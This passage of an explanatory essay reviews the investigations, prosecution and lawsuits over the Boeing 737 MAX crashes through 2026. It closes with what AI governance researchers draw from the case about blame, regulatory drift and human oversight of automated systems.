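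The system could therefore fail a thousand times more often, once in 10,000 hours, and still pass. According to the reviewers, the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from guidance on choosing which flight tests to run, and the FAA never meant it for this purpose. Both crashes happened in ordinary flight, where Boeing's milder grade applied, so this calculation did not cause them, but it does suggest that Boeing read the rules leniently.

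The review's most damaging criticism concerned the four seconds that Boeing allowed for a pilot's response. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault that they know is coming, often one second to recognize it and three more to react. Manufacturers used this test-flight delay to predict that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The reviewers found no studies to support the figures and traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

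The FAA and Boeing share responsibility for this number. The FAA had never justified it, and asked manufacturers for evidence only if they assumed pilots would recognize a fault in less than a second. Boeing relied on it even though one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the Ethiopian crew's mistake of cutting electric power to the trim before trimming all the way back, although it did not investigate how the crews flew. It asked the FAA to make sure the checklist stressed trimming electrically before using the cutout switches, and to consider what happens when a crew does these steps in the wrong order. It treated the wrong order as a crew error that the FAA and Boeing should have expected.

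### Indonesia's final report

Indonesia's transport accident investigator, the KNKT, published its findings on Lion Air 610 on October 25, 2019. Its investigators had both flight recorders, simulator tests, and the airline's training and maintenance records. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) states that its purpose is not to assign blame or liability. The investigators identified nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they define a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

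Five of the nine factors concern MCAS, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the lack of information in the manuals and the AOA Disagree alert. Three more concern the faulty sensor and the incomplete records of the problems it caused. The ninth is how the crew handled the emergency.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated the sensor while refurbishing it. The FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the report came out, the Los Angeles Times reported. The KNKT could not establish whether anyone had properly tested the sensor after installing it in Bali, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*.

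The previous evening's crew left the main symptoms out of the log and returned the cutout switches to normal after landing, which removed a clue the mechanics might have noticed. The investigators called the captain's decision to fly on to Jakarta "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 27 flights since 2001 on which a 737's stick shaker started during or shortly after takeoff, and only five of those crews, including this one, continued to their destination.

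In Jakarta, an engineer followed the procedure for disagreeing altitude readings but skipped a required leak test. The KNKT pointed out that even the complete procedure would not have found the fault, because it did not include checking the angle-of-attack values. The procedure for an AOA Disagree alert included that check. Boeing had put off repairing the alert partly because mechanics would still get other messages about the sensors, but none of those messages revealed this fault.

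The KNKT judged the crew's workload before the flaps came up to be high but manageable. Harvino could not recall the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots are expected to memorize, and he had trouble finding the checklist, which is the second entry in the index on the handbook's cover. His training records contained remarks about checklists and aircraft handling. Lion Air had responded with extra briefings and practice, which the investigators judged ineffective. They also thought that Suneja had learned from training or experience to keep trimming the nose up, and that Harvino had not. By the end, Harvino was pulling on the column with as much as 103 pounds of force.

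These findings are harder to dismiss than the general claims about foreign pilots, because the training records date from before the crash. But the investigators also found that the checklist Harvino was looking for would not have worked. The crew is supposed to compare airspeed indicators once the aircraft is stable and in trim, and it could not be while MCAS kept moving the stabilizer. Under the checklist, an airspeed reading also counts as unreliable only if it is off by more than 20 knots, and the pilots' two indicators differed by about 15.

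Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond to MCAS, according to a Seattle Times account cited in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. That is twice as long as Boeing had assumed, and one of the crews had a third pilot to help. The NTSB told the Senate that the KNKT had repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 of its own, addressed to seven organizations.

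### The House report

Much of the account of MCAS's design depends on a report that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in September 2020. Over 18 months, the committee collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, conducted two dozen official interviews and held five hearings. It could obtain internal emails and question managers, so its evidence on what Boeing knew is better than that of the accident investigators.

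The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) groups the findings under five themes. The staff concluded that competition with Airbus led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety, and that Boeing made false assumptions about MCAS and about pilots. They accused the company of a "culture of concealment" towards the FAA, airlines and pilots. They also found that some Boeing employees who did approval work for the FAA had conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

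The report also criticizes Boeing and the FAA for being quick to blame the Lion Air pilots. Boeing's ten-second test and the FAA's own risk estimate gave them reasons for caution that the public did not know about.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republicans called it partisan. That criticism is strongest against the staff's judgements about motive, such as the charge that the industry had captured the FAA. It is weaker against the findings on Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's poor knowledge of MCAS, because the international reviewers had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. The committee investigated design and certification, not the pilots' actions, so its emphasis on Boeing does not show that the crews flew well.

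Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Two crashes from the same cause, in an aircraft less than two years into airline service, are much stronger evidence of this than a single crash would be, because no set of rules prevents every accident. Hart had written more mildly in his letter to the FAA that as systems grow more complex, meeting every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

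The MAX may not have complied with FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to recheck the MAX against three of them, including the one on stall tests. The review could not rule out that MCAS was in effect a stall protection system, though Boeing insisted it was not. If it was, its dependence on one sensor went against FAA guidance.

### The conditions for flying again

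The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and required new software and new pilot training before the aircraft could return to service. Boeing had decided on the main changes to MCAS by October 2019, when Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* described them.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. This change would have prevented both crashes, since only the left sensor was wrong on each flight. It also implies that the crew was not an adequate backup for a single sensor. MCAS can now activate only once for each high reading, so the design no longer depends on the pilot repeatedly trimming all the way back.

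The redesign also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that a pilot can always hold the nose up by pulling on the column, even without realizing that the trim has moved. Boeing had told the NTSB that the column alone was enough on the original aircraft, but the Indonesian investigators' simulator test showed that it was not.

The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots, including practice with an MCAS failure. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a simulator requirement. The requirement implies that written guidance is not enough to prepare pilots for such a failure. It also gives some support to critics of the crews, because training would be pointless if pilots' skill made no difference. But Yared and Ahmed Nur had received only the written guidance.

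Boeing's changes to MCAS after the crashes are some evidence that the original design was negligent, because Boeing had already built similar protections into the tanker version. The redesign does not prove negligence, since manufacturers often add more protection after an accident than the evidence requires.

### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Ethiopia's accident investigator, the EAIB, released its final report in late December 2022, almost four years after the crash. It gave the probable cause as MCAS's "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down movements after a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. All the contributing factors it listed also concerned MCAS.

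The EAIB's final report left out the comments the NTSB had sent on the draft. The NTSB published them itself on December 27, which it called an "unusual step" (NTSB, 2022). It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The EAIB blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. France's accident investigator, the BEA, which had worked on the case from the start, agreed with the NTSB. It cited wind tunnel tests, modelling and the sensor maker's analysis of how the part could fail, all of which the EAIB had seen in September 2019. The evidence better supports a bird strike. The cause matters for judging Boeing's manufacturing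 but not MCAS, which should have tolerated the loss of one sensor for any reason.

The NTSB also called it misleading to say that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Ethiopian Airlines, however, had passed it on only through Logipad, its system for distributing documents to crews. The BEA wanted this reliance on Logipad listed as a contributing factor, because the airline could not tell whether its pilots had read or understood the material.

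The BEA mainly objected that the EAIB had said too little about the crew, especially in the period before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker started, the procedure called for the pilots to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. Yared instead tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the last attempt. Neither pilot mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings, and the BEA thought they had probably never seen them. It described Ahmed Nur as overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker began, and regretted that passages showing his difficulties had been left out of the cockpit transcript the EAIB published.

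When MCAS first moved the stabilizer, from 4.6 to 2.1 units, Yared pulled on the column with at least 100 pounds of force but trimmed for only two seconds. He trimmed for nine seconds against the second activation, which cancelled that movement but not the first one. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units when the crew cut its electric power. Crews who later repeated the flight in Boeing's simulator felt it was instinctive to trim as much as they needed. They presumably knew what they were there to test, which weakens the comparison, and the international reviewers had warned against judging airline pilots by how people with that advantage perform.

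A mechanical fault also contributed to some of these errors. The false reading made the aircraft calculate a minimum speed above its maximum permitted speed of 340 knots, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The same fault kept the autothrottle from changing mode, which left the engines at takeoff thrust. The pilots should have noticed and throttled back, but automation had helped to create the excess speed that critics blamed on them.

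Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design. The BEA wrote only that the crew's actions and poor coordination "played a role", and asked for an analysis of how training, experience and the airline's organization might explain them.

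Each agency's country had a stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The BEA's criticism is harder to attribute to national interest, since France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

Every inquiry that examined the design of MCAS found that the system acted on a false reading and that Boeing had expected too much of pilots. The NTSB and the BEA did not withdraw any of these findings when they objected to the Ethiopian report. The EAIB's silence about the crew of flight 302 is hard to defend. The thrust setting and the incomplete trimming clearly qualify as contributing factors under Indonesia's definition, because correcting either would have made the crash less likely.

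The NTSB is probably also right that the crew could have recovered the aircraft, since another crew had landed safely with a similar fault. But this claim is about what pilots could have done by following the procedures. In 2019 the NTSB had asked how crews actually respond when several alarms start at once, and found that Boeing had never tested it.

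## Who was held responsible, 2021 to 2026, and what AI researchers take from the case

Accident investigators explain crashes but cannot punish anyone for them. Legal responsibility for the MAX crashes was mostly a matter for US prosecutors and courts, and the US criminal case against Boeing lasted from January 2021 until May 2026.

### The 2021 agreement

On January 7, 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day it filed a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, under which prosecutors would postpone a trial and drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. As a result, the group based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

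The charge was much narrower than the public criticism of Boeing. Prosecutors did not charge the company with causing the deaths, or over MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the hazard grade or the reaction time Boeing assumed for pilots.

Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion. About 70 percent of this was for airlines that had lost money during the grounding, and Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid them. Another $500 million was for the victims' relatives. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding full simulator training. Sentencing guidelines allowed a penalty of up to twice that amount.

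The prosecutors wrote that the wrongdoing was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. They also noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, who judged airworthiness, about MCAS's wider range. Partly for these reasons, they decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manuals, was the only person to stand trial. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

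Prosecutors said, and Boeing accepted in its own case, that two technical pilots misled the FAA about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The victims' families said in a court filing, the *Victims Families Proffer* (2022), that Forkner and a colleague discovered that MCAS had a wider range than they had thought, then deceived the FAA about it and told the agency to delete MCAS from its training report. If that is right, Forkner's request of January 2017 is much harder to defend than the one he made in March 2016, when he may not have known about the redesign. Unlike the pilots on the two flights that crashed, he was not handling an emergency, and he had time to correct what he had told the FAA.

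Forkner's central defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failure of Boeing's corporate culture. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Judge Reed O'Connor recalled this defence and wrote that the government agreed with its theme, because the facts Boeing had admitted concerned the company's culture. But in 2021 the prosecutors had written that the misconduct was limited to a few people and did not involve senior management.

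There is a good case that Forkner took more than his share of the blame for the crashes, even if he deceived the FAA. He did not choose the single sensor or approve the stronger MCAS, and Boeing saved the $243.6 million. None of this would excuse misleading a regulator, and his acquittal means only that the jury had reasonable doubt.

### The failed plea and the dismissal

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The families' lawyer argued on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that this exposed Boeing's failure to keep its side of the agreement. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page.

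In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation. O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

The prosecutors then stopped seeking a conviction. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on May 29, they agreed to drop the charge in return for payments and reforms, but could bring it back if Boeing broke the terms. Boeing again admitted that the facts amounted to a crime. The prosecutors' summary of the offence referred to Boeing acting "through its employees" and no longer singled out two technical pilots.

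| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | a further $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | a further $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1,770 million | none |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programs | no set sum | at least $455 million |
| Outside check on Boeing | none, but Boeing reports to prosecutors | a consultant hired by Boeing |

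The 2025 agreement divides the families' money equally among the estates of the 346 people who died, which gives each about $1.3 million.

Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he disagreed with the government on nearly every point. He wrote that the government's deal with Boeing did not hold the company accountable enough to keep air travellers safe. A year earlier, the government had insisted that Boeing could not reform itself without an independent monitor, but it now trusted Boeing to pick its own consultant.

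The prosecutors also argued that they might lose at trial, citing Forkner's acquittal. O'Connor called this "unserious", because the prosecutors held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and its chief legal officer. His point is convincing, since Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the facts in that confession if it was prosecuted on the deferred charge. Forkner had made no such promise, and a jury that accepted his defence that he was a scapegoat would have had more reason to convict Boeing.

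O'Connor granted the dismissal because a judge in his circuit may refuse one only if prosecutors give no real reasons or act in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe. A judge may not refuse just because he or she thinks a dismissal is against the public interest.

### The families' appeals

Some of the families had been fighting the government's handling of the case for years. In February 2020 the Department of Justice falsely told a representative of the Ethiopian 302 families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologized and blamed an internal miscommunication. It also negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families, because it believed they did not count as victims of the crime.

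Judge O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the families had rights as crime victims because Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them. The ruling tied the deaths to the deception of the FAA, though it was not a trial verdict. In February 2023 he found that the Justice Department had violated the families' right to be consulted about its agreement with Boeing, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

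The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' last challenges on March 31, 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the department had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, that the complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone, and that they had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could use the mootness rule as a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, published May 26, 2026).

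The Fifth Circuit judges attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This explanation fits a fraud about training and treats the pilots' ignorance as a result of Boeing's actions. But it is incomplete as an account of the accidents because it leaves out the sensor and the design, and it applies better to Lion Air 610 than to Ethiopian 302.

### The civil cases

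In 2021, Boeing accepted civil liability to the families of those killed on Ethiopian 302, the flight on which the NTSB and the BEA thought the crew's errors mattered most. That is hard to reconcile with Dennis Muilenburg's claim in April 2019 that Boeing had found no technical gap in the design. However, accepting liability settles who pays, and a company can have good reasons to do it without believing that the pilots flew well.

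Boeing settled the great majority of claims on undisclosed terms, so the total it has paid is not public. A few families went to trial over damages. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, and in August another awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, also led the appeal in the criminal case. Her lawyer said she wanted justice from a jury and would not take money directly from Boeing.

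The pilots' union at Southwest Airlines has also sued Boeing for wages its members lost when the grounding cut their hours. The US Supreme Court rejected Boeing's appeal in that case, as Tyree (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit*.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over the system. The metaphor comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision.

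Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that the operator gets blamed because their failure to step in is the easiest part of the accident to see, and because they are often formally the last safeguard. Elish, quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), found another reason in the crash of Air France 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognized, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

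The early response to the MAX crashes closely matches this. MCAS did what its specification required when it received a high reading, and Boeing and the FAA had both counted on pilots as the safeguard. Muilenburg could therefore say that the design had no gap and turn to what the crews had or had not done, and the pilots had died and could not answer him.

The match weakens from late 2019. Investigators traced the crashes to the design and its assumptions, and prosecutors charged Boeing, which also paid the families. Porter and colleagues also describe a "liability sink", in which the operator bears the legal consequences because operators are often the easiest to sue. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber. In the MAX case, Boeing bore the legal cost from the start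 because it was within reach of American courts and was the only party that could pay on this scale.

The term also implies that the operator had little control, which is only partly true of these crews. Both made mistakes they had the means to avoid. Porter and colleagues allow that an operator may deserve some of the blame but not all of it.

Forkner resembles a moral crumple zone in one way, because he stood trial for a small part of a failure that involved many people above and around him. But he was not an operator who lost control of a machine. If the prosecution was right, he knew what had changed and chose to mislead the FAA, and he would deserve the blame for that.

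### How AI researchers use the case

The 737 MAX appears in AI papers mostly as a warning about organizations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died.

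Barkett and colleagues name four causes of this drift: commercial or schedule pressure, treating past success as proof of safety, internal divisions that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They use the MAX mainly to illustrate the last. Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work, and the paper compares this to AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. It recommends outside evaluators who do not depend on the developers for money or access.

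The evidence on delegated certification supports that comparison, but the case fits the rest of the theory less well. Shuttle engineers had grown used to visible damage over years, whereas no comparable series of false MCAS activations preceded Lion Air 610. A better example of drift is the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds, which manufacturers kept using for decades without supporting studies. Vaughan's theory also doesn't depend on bad faith, while Boeing admitted to deliberate deception. The paper's statement that neither crew could override MCAS is too simple, because the Ethiopian crew did stop it.

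Barkett and colleagues concede they cannot prove the same drift is under way at AI companies. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose judging by what the revision follows, with new safety findings suggesting learning and competitors' moves suggesting drift.

Kroll and colleagues group past disasters under six "unlearned lessons" for AI. One, "Kick the Can", covers shifting blame onto operators, with the Uber crash, Air France 447 and Chernobyl as examples. They place the 737 MAX under a different lesson, about incentives. In their account, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS and to argue that the system's record on the military tanker was enough evidence of its safety, although the MAX version differed in ways that pilots never learned about. They see an equivalent in AI companies that reward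 releases and growth and give safety reviewers no veto.

This choice is reasonable, because the wish to avoid simulator training explains much of what Boeing did and the attempt to blame the pilots did not last. The case would also have served as an example of displaced blame. It shows how commercial pressure and displaced blame can be connected, since the commercial goal that kept MCAS out of the training also made a crew more likely to mishandle a failure and look incompetent afterwards.

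### When an overseer is responsible

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible only if that person had knowledge and control. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could have acted differently in practice and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, argues that to be responsible they must be aware of the situation, able to intervene and free to decide. In her view, people who were misinformed are not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth.

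Time to act is part of the ability to intervene, but it is treated separately here because Boeing's safety case depended on it. The table applies the conditions to both crews and to Boeing, which relied on them.

| Condition | Lion Air 610 crew | Ethiopian 302 crew | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | None of MCAS; they should have known the runaway stabilizer checklist | Written guidance only, with no simulator practice | Full design records, including the ten-second test |
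| Time to act | Several minutes for Suneja and about one for Harvino, amid other alarms | Under a minute before the trim was badly wrong, then a few minutes to recover | Years before the first crash and four months before the second |
| Effective control | Cutout switches available throughout | Switches stopped MCAS, but the hand wheel would not turn | Could change the software, manuals and training |

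The Lion Air crew had the means to stop MCAS but didn't know enough to understand what it was doing. This excuses their failure to diagnose the problem more than Suneja's failure to tell Harvino how much trimming the aircraft needed, which required no knowledge of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew enough to use the right switches. Their main difficulty was that they had lost control of the aircraft, partly through their own mistakes.

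Porter and colleagues also test the duty itself, which should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other tasks. The role Boeing gave pilots did badly on this test. In 2018 nobody had told them that they were the backup for a single sensor, Boeing had no good evidence that they could respond in time, and the same sensor failure set off several other alarms that they had to deal with.

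Boeing met all three conditions, although the knowledge was scattered among its employees. Michael Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, and engineers who knew this were not the ones who approved the design. Porter and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to blame any one of them fairly. This problem may help explain why the Department of Justice obtained an admission from the company but no individual was convicted.

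### Limits of the comparison with AI

MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so it was not AI in the modern sense. An engineer could work out from the specification what it would do with a false reading, and a proper simulator test would have shown how pilots reacted. Developers of machine-learning systems do not write out every step the system takes and often cannot predict its output, so they have a better excuse than Boeing had when a particular failure surprises them. This unpredictability also weakens the case for relying on a human overseer, who usually knows less about the system than its developers do.

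The pilots had an off switch that worked on both flights where crews used it. Many people who oversee AI are less well equipped. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a nurse who has to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendations, often without the information needed to judge them. Even where an off switch exists, it may not undo what the system has already done. On Ethiopian 302, stopping MCAS did not move the stabilizer back. Someone who halts an AI agent after it has deleted files or sent money faces a similar problem.

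MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand, and the crews in both MAX crashes were overloaded. Researchers who study human oversight often worry about a different problem, people becoming complacent while they watch a machine do the work.

Aviation also makes it unusually easy to find out who did what. Flight recorders captured each movement of the trim, agencies independent of Boeing analysed the data, and a second crash with the same pattern removed most of the doubt about the first. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI failures are more diffuse and harder to measure, and recommend an investigator modelled on the NTSB. Such an agency would need AI companies to keep records of what their systems and operators did, as airlines have to.
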